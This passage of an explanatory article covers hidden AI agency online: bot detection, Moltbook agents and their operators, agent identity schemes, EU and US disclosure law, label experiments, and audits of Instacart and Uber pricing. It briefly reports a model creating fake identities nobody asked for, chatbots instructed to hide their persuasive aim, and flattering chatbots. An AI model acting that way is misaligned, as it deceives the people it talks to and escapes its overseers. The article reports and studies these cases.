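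A shadowban, like those Reddit's filters imposed on some of the Zurich accounts, is worse in one respect, because it is itself a form of hidden agency. A real person shadowbanned by mistake could keep posting for weeks without knowing that nobody else saw the posts, and so would have no reason to complain.

Accusations from other users do harm too, even if the platform takes no action. Calling someone a bot is an easy way to dismiss their argument, and the accused person can do little to prove otherwise, since a language model can also insist that it is human. The real people who talked to judges alongside GPT-4.5 mostly failed to convince them that they were human, even in a live conversation. Judges associated informal writing with people, so those who write carefully may attract more suspicion, though the Turing test did not measure this. On DartPost, participants reported 35 of the 225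 human accounts at least once. Many of those accounts were inactive, so the risk of being reported may have been higher for people who posted.

### Whose decision was it?

In 2026 Wikipedia blocked an agent called Tom from editing. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) quotes a blog post in Tom's name about the dispute. Editors had asked whether a human was behind the account and, if so, who. Tom conceded that it was a bot, but according to the post it had chosen its articles itself. The editors had recognised the agent but could not check that claim.

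The answer affects who is to blame. In the AISI incident, for example, a model created fake identities that nobody had asked for, but an operator could order an agent to do the same and then blame the model.

On Moltbook, where every account is supposed to be an agent, the main difficulty is recognising human influence. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), operators write text files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and some people got round the check meant to keep humans out. Li cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each.

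In *Behind the Prompt*, a study of 370,737 posts by 46,872 Moltbook agents, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can tell from the outside whether a particular post was the agent's own or its operator's. If an agent posts a joke about crabs at noon, it may have come up with the joke itself, or its operator may have privately told it to post one around then. The text, time, votes and replies could be the same in both cases. An operator could write such an instruction for any post, so no post can prove that the agent acted on its own.

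Zerhoudi and colleagues allow one partial exception. If an agent comments on an unexpected event faster than a person could write an instruction, the comment is more likely to be the agent's own, though a slow comment proves nothing either way. But an operator may have told the agent in advance to comment on all breaking news, so a fast reaction shows only that nobody dictated that particular comment.

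Zerhoudi and colleagues' conjecture convincingly rules out certainty, but not a good guess. An operator could dictate every routine reply, but that would be tedious, so most are probably not dictated word for word. Whether a post is "the agent's own" is also a matter of degree, as the paper acknowledges, since an operator may give an agent anything from a general instruction to be helpful to the exact words of a post.

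### Can posting rhythms separate agent from operator?

Li is more optimistic. Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, a program that wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more on this site. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, while a person stepping in would make them less even. To measure this, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2. Gaps of 0.5, 1, 2 and 12.5 hours also average 4 hours but give a result above 1.

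Li classified accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. The remaining 82% of all accounts had posted too little to classify.

Li had no posts of known origin to check the method against, and relied mainly on evidence from a shutdown. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, after which operators had to log their agents in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-influenced agents returned first. But this conflicts with another passage, where Li attributes a rise in regular accounts after the restart to agents on timers resuming before their operators stepped in. If every agent needed a person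 to log it in, an agent's early return may show only that its operator was paying attention.

Other timing rules produce very different estimates. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) applied two to roughly 10,700 Moltbook agents. One looked for signs such as few posts at night and breaks of more than 12 hours, and flagged 8.8% of the agents as possibly controlled by people. The other flagged 20.1%. The samples and definitions differ from Li's, but the range of estimates, from 9% to 55%, suggests that the result depends heavily on the choice of rule.

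Even a better rule would not refute Zerhoudi and colleagues, because posting rhythm can at most suggest whether somebody intervened around the time of a post. If an operator tells an agent to promote a cryptocurrency every four hours and then leaves it alone, Li's method would count the account as autonomous because it posts regularly, even though it is doing exactly as instructed.

### What can be learned from whole groups

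A detector that is too unreliable to judge single accounts can still help to estimate how many agents a platform has. In the earlier example, it flagged 9.25% of all accounts. If its error rates are known, the true share of agents is

p = (flagged share − w) / (c − w) = (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05

This gives the correct 5%, although about half of the individual flags were wrong. However, the platform must know the detector's error rates. If the detector actually flagged 7% of people instead of 5%, the same number of flags would mean only 2.7% of accounts were agents. Because agents change, someone would have to keep measuring those rates on accounts already known to be run by people or by agents.

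Researchers can also compare groups of agents with some precision. Zerhoudi and colleagues ranked Moltbook's agents by signs such as a verified email address and a proven link to an owner, then compared the top 40% with the bottom 40%. One-shot accounts made up 52.4% of the bottom group and 17.8% of the top group. The top group also received more upvotes, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the ranking already included a reputation score of the kind that upvotes normally produce. These differences don't show what share of either group was following orders.

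Zerhoudi and colleagues cite the Hoeffding bound to explain why large groups are informative. For n independent accounts, the chance that a measured share differs from the true share by at least t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). With 100 accounts, the estimate is within about 14 percentage points of the true share at least 95% of the time. With 18,750, the size of their top group, it is within 1 point. But agents that share an operator are not independent. If each operator had 88 agents that all behaved alike, 18,750 agents would be only as informative as about 213 independent ones, and the margin would grow to about 9 points.

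Evidence about a group is most useful when the decision also concerns a group. Officials in the vaping consultation needed to know what the public thought, and they could discard the suspicious responses without proving who had sent any of them. If 100 of the discarded responses had been genuine, the overall result would have changed by well under one percentage point, but those 100 people would not have had their views counted.

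## Would it help to make agents identify themselves?

Since detectors miss many agents and wrongly flag people, platforms could instead require agents to identify themselves, or people to prove that they are people. Such rules would help websites tell one agent from another and make large networks of fake accounts more expensive. They would protect people less from an agent's influence, because an "AI" label alone rarely makes a message less persuasive. Even honest operators have a reason not to declare their agents, since websites and people often treat declared agents worse.

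### What each scheme proves

| Scheme | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A visible label, such as "AI" beside a username | Whoever runs the account or the platform chose to add it | Whether accounts without a label belong to people |
| Cryptographically signed traffic | A request came from the holder of a particular secret key | Which user sent the agent, and why |
| An agent identifier tied to a principal | A particular person or organisation authorised the agent | Whether somebody else is paying that principal |
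| A personhood credential | An enrolled person stands behind the account | Whether that person or a program writes the posts |

Labels are the easiest of these to implement and the only one people can read directly. The other three produce evidence for a website's software to check, so other users see the result only if the site displays it.

### One signed request, step by step

ChatGPT Agent signs its requests using a published standard called HTTP Message Signatures, according to Staufer and colleagues. Suppose the agent wants to open a shop's page about kettles:

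1. OpenAI has already created two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed web address.
2. The agent's software lists the details that the signature will cover, such as the shop's domain, the current time and the time at which the signature expires.
3. The software uses the private key to calculate a signature from that list, and sends both with the request.
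4. The shop, or a company that filters its traffic, looks up the public key and checks the signature against the list.
5. If they match and the signature has not expired, the shop knows that the request came from the holder of OpenAI's private key. It then decides whether to send the page.

A small example shows how a public key can check a signature that it cannot produce. Suppose the list is reduced to the number 5, the private key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. The agent's software raises 5 to the power of 7, which gives 78,125, and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature. The shop raises 14 to the power of 3, which gives 2,744, and also divides by 33. The remainder is 5, which matches the list's number, so the signature is valid. If somebody altered the list so that its number became 6, the shop would still get 5 from the signature and would reject the request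 because the numbers didn't match. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, but not from the enormous ones used in practice.

Any program can copy ChatGPT's user-agent string. ChatGPT Agent also signs its requests, and a copied signature soon expires and does not work on another site. But the agent signs every user's requests with the same OpenAI key, so the signature reveals little about the user. A site cannot use it to tell a fan buying one concert ticket from a tout who has sent the agent to buy fifty.

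### Naming the principal

In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that agents should identify both themselves and their principals. They want websites to let people act through agents, much as hospitals let a relative decide for a patient who cannot. A website can't reasonably be expected to respect an agent's authority to act for someone if it cannot check that authority. In return, they would require platforms to disclose which agents they block and why.

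Existing login standards could carry the information. OAuth 2.0, for example, already lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. A traveller might approve "one flight to Rome, under £200, by Friday", and the agent would show the airline a signed record of that approval. If the agent then booked three flights, the record would show that it had gone beyond its instructions.

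The main objection is privacy. People can read most public websites without giving their name, and would lose that freedom if their agents had to name them. Pattison and colleagues reply that in such cases an agent could, by default, prove that someone had authorised it without revealing who. This would protect someone reading a medical page, but it would also hide the identity of a lender whose agent gives mortgage advice on a housing forum. The other members would learn that the agent had a principal, but not that the principal sold mortgages. It seems reasonable to require more disclosure from agents that advise or negotiate with people than from agents that only read.

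An identifier can also name the wrong party. If the lender pays a marketing agency, which registers the agent, the agency's name is accurate but does not help the forum's members much. Disclosure would need to include whoever is paying, as rules on political advertising often require.

### One personhood check, step by step

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes the reverse approach, in which people prove that they are people and agents need not declare anything. Suppose a woman called Maria wants to join a forum that requires such proof:

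1. Maria visits an issuer, such as a government office, and shows her passport. The issuer checks that she is a real person who does not already have a credential.
2. Her phone creates a secret number. The issuer signs it in a way that does not reveal the number to the issuer, and this signed secret is her credential.
3. When Maria joins the forum, her phone combines the secret with the forum's name to produce a pseudonym. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows that the pseudonym comes from a validly signed secret without revealing the secret.
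4. The forum checks the proof and whether it already has an account under that pseudonym. If Maria tries to open a second account, her phone produces the same pseudonym and the forum can refuse.
5. On a dating site, the same secret produces a different pseudonym, so the two sites cannot link her accounts by comparing pseudonyms. The issuer does not learn that she joined either.

The check limits how many accounts a person can open, but not what the person does with them. Maria could let a program write all her posts, and the forum would still count her as a verified person. The credential would work better against the operator of a thousand fake accounts, who would need credentials from a thousand people. Some people would lend or sell theirs, and thieves would steal others, but getting credentials in these ways would take more money or effort than opening accounts without them.

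Critics object that the mathematics protects privacy in only part of the process. The issuer still has to hold documents or body measurements to prevent people from enrolling twice. World, a project Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises for this purpose. A forum can still recognise Maria by her email address or writing style. Supporters reply that many sites already ask for a phone number or an identity document, which reveals far more.

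Exclusion is harder to deal with. Refugees may have no passport, some older people have no smartphone, and some people refuse eye scans. An issuer that wrongly withdrew Maria's credential could lock her out of many sites at once. Adler and colleagues suggest having several issuers and keeping other ways to use a site. Several issuers would give people alternatives, but anyone who enrolled with five of them could have five accounts. Keeping the check optional would help only as long as sites treated unverified people about as well as verified ones. If a forum ranked unverified people's posts last, few people would read them.

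### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets out four disclosure duties, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, postponed only parts of the duty to mark AI-generated content. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and the requirement that watermark detection work across systems takes effect on 2 February 2027. Breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

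At least four US states also have disclosure laws. California's 2018 bot law bans using a bot to mislead people about whether it is artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Utah requires businesses to disclose that they are using generative AI when a consumer clearly asks, and requires licensed professionals to disclose it without being asked in some high-risk conversations. Maine bans chatbots that could mislead consumers into thinking they are dealing with a human, unless the business tells them they are not. New York requires companies that offer AI companions to remind users regularly that the companion is not human, and a similar California law took effect in January 2026.

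The table shows which of the four hidden facts each rule covers: that software is acting, whom it acts for, what its goal is, and what it does to people.

| Rule | Who must disclose | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1), on AI that interacts with people | The system's provider | That software is acting and, in the Commission's view, whom an agent acts for |
| Article 50(2), on generated content | The system's provider | That software made the content, through a mark that other software can read |
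| Article 50(3), on recognising emotions or sorting people by their bodies | The organisation using the system | That software is acting and, roughly, what it is for |
| Article 50(4), on deepfakes and some texts of public interest | The organisation using the system | That software made or altered the content |
| The state laws | Mostly the business using or offering the software | That software is acting |

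None of these rules covers the software's effect on people, and few cover its aim. Even the duty to name an agent's principal is uncertain. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that agents must disclose "their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting", but the guidelines are not binding, and Article 50(1) itself requires only that people be told they are dealing with an AI system.

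The guidelines also leave out much of the software in earlier examples. Article 50(1) does not cover recommenders, such as a feed that hides a friend's posts. Simple rule-based programs are not AI systems under the Act, so it probably excludes a script that ticks three boxes in a consultation on vaping. A personal agent that chats with someone on a dating site must identify itself, but a person who copies a chatbot's lines into the chat does not have to say so. The Act also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. This exemption might cover an experiment like the one on r/changemyview, although research ethics rules would still apply. California's bot law would probably not have covered that experiment either, because the accounts were not selling anything or seeking votes.

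A voluntary code of practice accompanies Article 50. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version in June. According to the law firm PLMJ, signatories can mark content with digitally signed metadata and imperceptible watermarks. But another law firm, Covington, pointed out that the draft covered only the duties on generated content, deepfakes and published text. The final code has the same focus, so it offers little guidance on how an agent should identify itself.

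### A label does little to weaken an argument

Early experiments suggested that disclosure made a large difference. Luo and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as skilled staff, but telling customers at the start of the call that they were talking to a chatbot cut purchases by about 80%. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated game in which each player could cooperate or take advantage of the other. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but only while people believed they were playing with a human.

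People in 2019 had little experience of capable chatbots, and both studies measured how people treated the bot, not whether it changed their opinions. Later experiments on persuasion have mostly found that an AI label makes little difference. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) told some participants that a policy message came from an AI, told others that it came from a human, and gave a third group no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect. Nearly 95% of participants who saw a label believed it, so disbelief does not explain the result.

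Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels in live conversations just before Article 50 took effect. They asked 1,500 British adults for their view on one of 60 policies, then had each of them talk to a chatbot that argued for a given position on it. The chatbot was the same for everyone, and only the notice on the screen differed:

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
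|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label failed even though 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. It gave them little new information, since at least 98% of every group recognised that they were talking to an AI. The fuller notice revealed which position the chatbot would argue for, how it would argue, and that it had instructions to hide its goal. People who read this notice argued back more in their heads and had a lower opinion of the campaign's methods.

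The fuller notice combined several facts, so the experiment does not show which mattered. Learning that an agent was instructed to hide something may put people off more than learning that a campaign wants their support. The researchers also chose policies on which people had been easy to persuade, and few campaigns would voluntarily show such a frank notice. Still, this is the best evidence so far that disclosing an agent's aim can protect people when disclosing that it is software does not.

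Some fuller warnings work less well. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that tended to flatter and agree with its users. A basic AI label had no measurable effect. Warnings about the flattery slightly lowered trust in the chatbot, but had only a limited effect on whether people followed its advice. The warning and "Sponsored" labels in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment also left most of the chatbot's influence in place. A warning may work better when it specifies what to watch for, such as the position a chatbot is about to defend.

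### People offer less to an agent they recognise

Labels can still change how people treat an agent when money is at stake. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), groups of three bargained over how to split 12 points, and any two players could make a deal without the third. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but all 2,234 participants were people. Any consistent difference between players labelled "Human" and players labelled "AI" therefore came from the labels, not from how software bargains.

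In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about £0.73 a round and those labelled human about £0.88, a difference of 18%. Players labelled AI joined slightly fewer deals, but most of the gap came from getting less when they did join. The gap began with the first offers, in which human-labelled players facing one opponent of each kind offered the human 3.3 points on average and the AI 2.4. The gap did not shrink noticeably over ten rounds.

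The gap was almost the same among participants who read that the AI players were acting on behalf of humans, even though a low offer would then cost a person money. The experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit from naming a human principal, but there was no sign of a large one. Someone who sends an openly labelled agent to negotiate might therefore get a worse deal than someone who negotiates in person or hides that they are using an agent.

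The penalty depends on whether people can single out the labelled player. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), three people and one program could each contribute to a shared fund. Participants saw only the group's total contributions, and they cooperated just as much when the program was labelled AI as when it was labelled human. They could not give the AI less without also giving less to the two other people.

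### What happens when an agent gives its name to a website

Websites may refuse a declared agent. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured how often this happens on popular sites. Cloaking means showing different visitors different versions of the same page. The researchers' program requested each page under 15 names, including those of AI agents, search engines and an invented research bot, and three times as an ordinary Chrome browser. Within each comparison, only the user-agent string, which carries the name, changed. The repeated Chrome requests showed how much a page varied by itself, for instance because an advertisement had rotated.

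The October 2026 test covered 4,705 sites from a list of the 10,000 most popular domains:

| Name the program gave | Share of sites that refused it |
|---|---|
| Firefox, another ordinary browser | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User, which fetches pages for Claude's users | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for ChatGPT's users | 21.2% |
| ClaudeBot, which collects training data | 27.8% |

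When the same program claimed to be Chrome, 61% of the refusals disappeared on a university network and 69% on a home connection. An agent's developer can therefore get into many more sites by copying a browser's name. Most of the remaining refusals probably came from sites that had detected other signs of automation, since about a tenth of sites refused any program that was not a full browser.

The researchers' program falsely identified itself as ChatGPT or Claude, so its refusal by a fifth of popular sites doesn't show that those sites penalize honest identification. When the researchers asked Anthropic's real fetcher to open pages that had blocked their imitation, it obtained 77% of them. Sites blocked it on only 2%, and the fetcher declined to open another 14%, for example because the site had asked such programs to stay away. The real fetcher uses internet addresses that Anthropic has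 published, so a website can verify it. The 5.7% for the unknown bot also suggests that a small developer could use an honest name of its own and lose little access, at least until the name became well known.

Users rarely see why an agent failed. Fetchers such as ChatGPT-User received 88% of their refusals from sites whose published instructions for automated visitors did not exclude them. The traffic-filtering companies Cloudflare and Akamai served about half of the sites but accounted for three-quarters of the refusals. Whether websites should be free to block people's personal agents is a separate dispute.

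A website can also send an agent that identifies itself a page that its user would never see. One major news publisher included a bank's sponsored text in the page it gave every visitor with an AI name, but not in the page it gave ordinary browsers. A user who asked an agent to summarise the news could receive the bank's message with no sign that anyone had paid for it. The researchers found only one clear case of this kind, which doesn't show that the practice is common, but does show that an agent can expose its user to hidden agency by identifying itself.

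### When does hiding pay?

Suppose a platform requires agents to disclose themselves, detects 70% of those that don't, and fines the operator 10 for each one it detects. An operator who hides an agent pays 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, so hiding is profitable when it gains the operator more than 7.

This assumes that the operator keeps the gain even when caught, as a seller might keep the money from sales already made. If the platform also takes back the gain, the operator keeps it only 30% of the time, so hiding is profitable only when 0.3 × gain is more than 7, which means a gain above about 23. Recovering the gain can deter operators much more than the fine alone. If the detection rate fell to 35% and operators kept their gains, hiding would be profitable for any gain above 3.5.

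Larger fines deter more operators, but people whom the detector wrongly flags have to pay them too. A platform with few agents could fine as many of these people as operators.

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, built a fuller model of this choice for people who publish on sites such as YouTube. Creators can make something themselves, use AI and label it, or use AI and hide it. A label costs them some of their audience's interest. If the platform catches them hiding AI, they lose more interest and may also pay a penalty. Leaving out production costs and the platform's share, which are the same for both ways of using AI, the comparison is

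labelling: f × v

hiding: β × (f × k × v − p) + (1 − β) × v

Here v is the quality of the content, f is the share of its value that remains after an AI label, and k is the share of that value left after being caught. β is the chance of detection and p is the penalty. With v = 1, k = 0.8 and a 70% chance of detection, three creators with different audiences would face these choices:

| Value remaining after a label | Payoff from labelling | Payoff from hiding, with no penalty | Penalty needed to make labelling pay better |
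|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | None |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.64 | More than 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.47 | More than 0.24 |

Creators with the most sceptical audiences have the strongest reason to hide their use of AI, while those whose audiences hardly mind would label their work anyway. The 2019 sales bots, which lost about 80% of their purchases when they disclosed that they were bots, would come below the bottom row.

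In the model, a platform profits from requiring labels only when AI content is moderately good and moderately cheap to make. Once AI content is very good, the platform earns most by setting the penalty for not labeling at zero, even though some creators then hide their use of AI. Creators as a group always earn less when the platform requires labels. If the model is roughly right, self-interest will not reliably lead platforms to enforce disclosure, which is an argument for a legal duty.

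The model makes enforcement look easier than it is. It assumes that a creator wrongly accused of using AI can always clear their name at no cost. It also assumes that audiences value labelled content less, but the persuasion experiments suggest this is not always true.

### Patients who did not tell their doctors

People may hide their use of AI even when no rule or fine is involved. In *Catch the Patient, Not the AI*, Feng He (2026) studied 337 discussions on a Chinese forum for people with lymphoma, a blood cancer, and their families. Many members used chatbots to understand test results or check a doctor's advice, and thought this saved doctors time. The few doctors whose views appeared on the forum mostly disliked the practice. Members warned one another not to confront a doctor with a chatbot's answers, and some hid their use of AI from their doctors to protect the relationship.

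Forum members were much more open with one another, though some posted AI-written summaries of new drugs without sources. In 73% of the discussions, members responded to the frightened person or the medical question without commenting on the AI. The study does not count how many patients hid their use of AI from a doctor, and it cannot include those who never mentioned AI on the forum.

Another account on the forum repeatedly recommended two AI tools in unrelated discussions, using nearly identical posts. It made more than 80% of all mentions of those tools. An "AI" label would not have shown who was behind the account.

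Requiring members to label AI-written posts could help readers ask for sources, but it would not affect what patients told their doctors. Patients would have less reason to hide their use of AI if doctors treated it as an ordinary part of a consultation, as the study suggests. A doctor who knew what the chatbot had told a patient could also correct any errors.

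## How can outsiders find out what a platform's software is doing?

Outsiders can often find out what a platform's software does to particular people, such as showing two shoppers different prices for the same eggs. Finding out why is much harder, because it usually takes experiments that only the owner can run. Outsiders' main tool is the audit, a systematic test of what a system does, carried out by or for people who do not control it.

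### What each kind of audit can prove

| Method | What it can prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | That one chosen difference, such as age, changes what the software shows | Invented accounts may not resemble real users |
| Many users comparing results | That the software treats people differently at the same moment | The reason usually stays unknown |
| Donated data | What real people saw over weeks or months | Volunteers may be unusual |
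| Legal requests for one's own data | What the company recorded about a person, including things it never displays | The company decides what to record and how |
| Researchers' access under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act | Patterns across a whole platform | It covers only the largest platforms, and only risks within the EU |

Test accounts give the clearest evidence of cause. To find out whether a video site treats teenagers differently, an auditor could create two accounts that differ only in stated age, play the same videos on both, and compare the recommendations. The auditor also needs two accounts with the same stated age, because recommendations vary by chance. Age matters only if the first pair's recommendations differ more than the second pair's.

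Test accounts lack the friends, habits and years of history that real users have. But real users also differ from one another in many ways, so it is harder to tell which difference the software responded to. Two recent audits show that real users can still find out a lot.

### Instacart: the same basket at different prices

In September 2025, volunteers filled identical baskets on Instacart, an American online grocery service, and compared the prices. The consumer group Consumer Reports ran the tests with the think tank Groundwork Collaborative and the non-profit news organisation More Perfect Union. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests in four cities. Four tests took place over video calls and one in a conference room. In each test, volunteers chose the same store at the same time, added the same 18 to 20 items, and took screenshots. They chose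 pickup or entered the store's own address for delivery, to keep delivery costs out of the comparison.

Altogether 437 people took part. Many of their files were incomplete or showed the wrong product, so the researchers analysed only 193. They found that:

- 74% of the items had more than one price. A dozen eggs at one Safeway supermarket cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79.
- For those items, the highest price was 13% above the lowest on average, and 23% at most.
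- Whole baskets varied by about 7% on average. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same one came to $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

Two screenshots are enough to prove that a price differs, so losing more than half the files only slightly weakens the main finding. In November, 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found similar price differences at four more chains.

The researchers also tested whether shoppers' age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart predicted their prices, and found no meaningful link. This fits Instacart's own account, which was that it assigned shoppers to price groups at random and used no personal data in these tests. It does not rule out small differences, though. Suppose that baskets typically cost $3 more or less than their store's average, and that 20 of the 193 shoppers belong to some minority. The gap between their average and everyone else's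 would have a standard error of

3 × √(1/20 + 1/173) ≈ $0.71

so these shoppers could be paying a dollar more each without the test reliably detecting it.

The estimate that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year is less secure. It is 7% of $17,424, Instacart's estimate of such a family's yearly grocery spending. But a family would pay that much more than another only if it nearly always got the most expensive basket and the other nearly always got the cheapest. If Instacart assigned prices at random for short periods, as it said it did, the higher and lower prices would largely even out for most families.

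The hidden agency here is unusually well documented because Instacart had advertised it to retailers: "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment." The audit also helped to show who the software was acting for. Instacart maintained that retailers set their own prices, but Target replied that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added its own charge, and had been testing how large to make that charge.

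The audit's findings came out on 9 December 2025. On 22 December Instacart stopped letting retailers show different shoppers different prices for the same item, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. By then, members of Congress had written to the company or to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Reuters had reported that the FTC was investigating. Retailers and food brands can still test promotions and discounts on shoppers. The audit had also found signs of these tests. Everyone at one Safeway saw the same $4.99 price for a bottle of ketchup, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59.

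### Uber: drivers who requested their own data

Until early 2023, Uber in the UK set fares by time and distance and kept a fixed share, most recently 25%. It then introduced "dynamic pricing", which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Uber also removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly statements and banned drivers from asking passengers what they had paid.

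In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) got round this by using data protection law, which entitles people in the UK and EU to a copy of the data a company holds on them. The team, based at the University of Oxford, worked for two years with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that makes such requests for drivers. In all, 258 drivers contributed records of more than 1.5 million trips made between 2016 and 2024.

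Fifteen drivers attended a workshop that helped decide what to measure. Uber does not count the time drivers spend waiting for a job as working time. The drivers valued a graph of hourly pay that included this time, and one of them called it "the real line".

Each driver's data came in 40 to 45 files. No trip number linked a fare to the matching payment, so the researchers paired them by time. From February 2022 to February 2023, the fare field apparently held something other than the passenger's fare, so they could not calculate Uber's share for that year.

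| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, by Uber's definition of working time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation, but fuel, insurance and other running costs are not deducted. The last row compares longer periods, and part of the rise may be due to inflation, which was high in Britain between them.

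Uber could keep more money at the same average percentage because it took a larger share of the fare on more expensive trips. Suppose it takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. The average of the two percentages is 25%, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50 total (£1 + £16). At a flat 25%, it would keep £12.50. A driver who saw only the average percentage would think nothing had changed. On some real trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

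For the 114 drivers with records for both years, average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Ninety-three earned less per hour and 21 earned more. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than the one across all drivers, which is hard to reconcile with their own figures unless these two averages are not adjusted for inflation.

They also tested whether pay had become harder to predict, using models trained on more than 60 details of each trip. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score below 0 is worse than guessing the average every time. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. This suggests that what drivers had learned about good times and places suddenly stopped being useful. A model trained on 2023 trips then scored 0.89 on 2024 trips, so pay seems to have followed new patterns that drivers could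 learn. However, a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023 trips, so some of the drop in 2023 may come from the models and not from Uber's pricing.

Dynamic pricing certainly caused the change in how Uber splits fares, since the split used to be fixed. Binns and colleagues accept that they cannot show it also caused the changes in hourly pay or waiting time, because passenger demand and the number of drivers were changing too. Drivers who sign up to request their data may also have had more trouble with Uber than most of its 100,000 UK drivers.

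Uber replied, "We do not recognise the figures in this report." According to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), a spokesperson added that UK drivers had earned over £1 billion between January and March, up from the same period a year earlier, and that each driver gets a weekly summary of what they and Uber received. Neither point rebuts the audit, because total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if there are more drivers or they work longer. A weekly average also hides the pattern in the example above, in which Uber takes the most from the most expensive trips.

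The method also takes a lot of work. Worker Info Exchange often had to complain to regulators or use lawyers before platforms handed over the data. In September 2026, Consumer Reports found that Americans have a similar problem in states whose laws give them a right to their data.

### What researchers can demand under European law

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act spares researchers from collecting data one volunteer at a time. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and provides two kinds of access. Researchers who are independent of commercial interests can get data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and the number of views. Those at research organisations can also apply for internal data:

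1. The researchers tell a national regulator which data they need to study a "systemic risk", such as harm to children or to elections.
2. The regulator checks their independence, funding and data security.
3. If it approves, it sends the platform a formal request.
4. The platform must provide the data, but can ask the regulator to amend the request if it does not have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

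The Digital Services Act's detailed rules on access to internal data took effect only in October 2025, so researchers have had little time to produce results. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller, reports that some 25 platforms now fall under the Act's strictest rules. Weller described the access as helpful but imperfect. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the platforms under these rules in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). The Act has no category for chatbots, so ChatGPT counts as a search engine.

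Enforcement has been slow and contested. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. In July 2026 it approved X's plan to correct its violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026), though approval alone does not give researchers the data. X's owner, Elon Musk, is trying to overturn the fine, and the US government has announced that it will join the case on his side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

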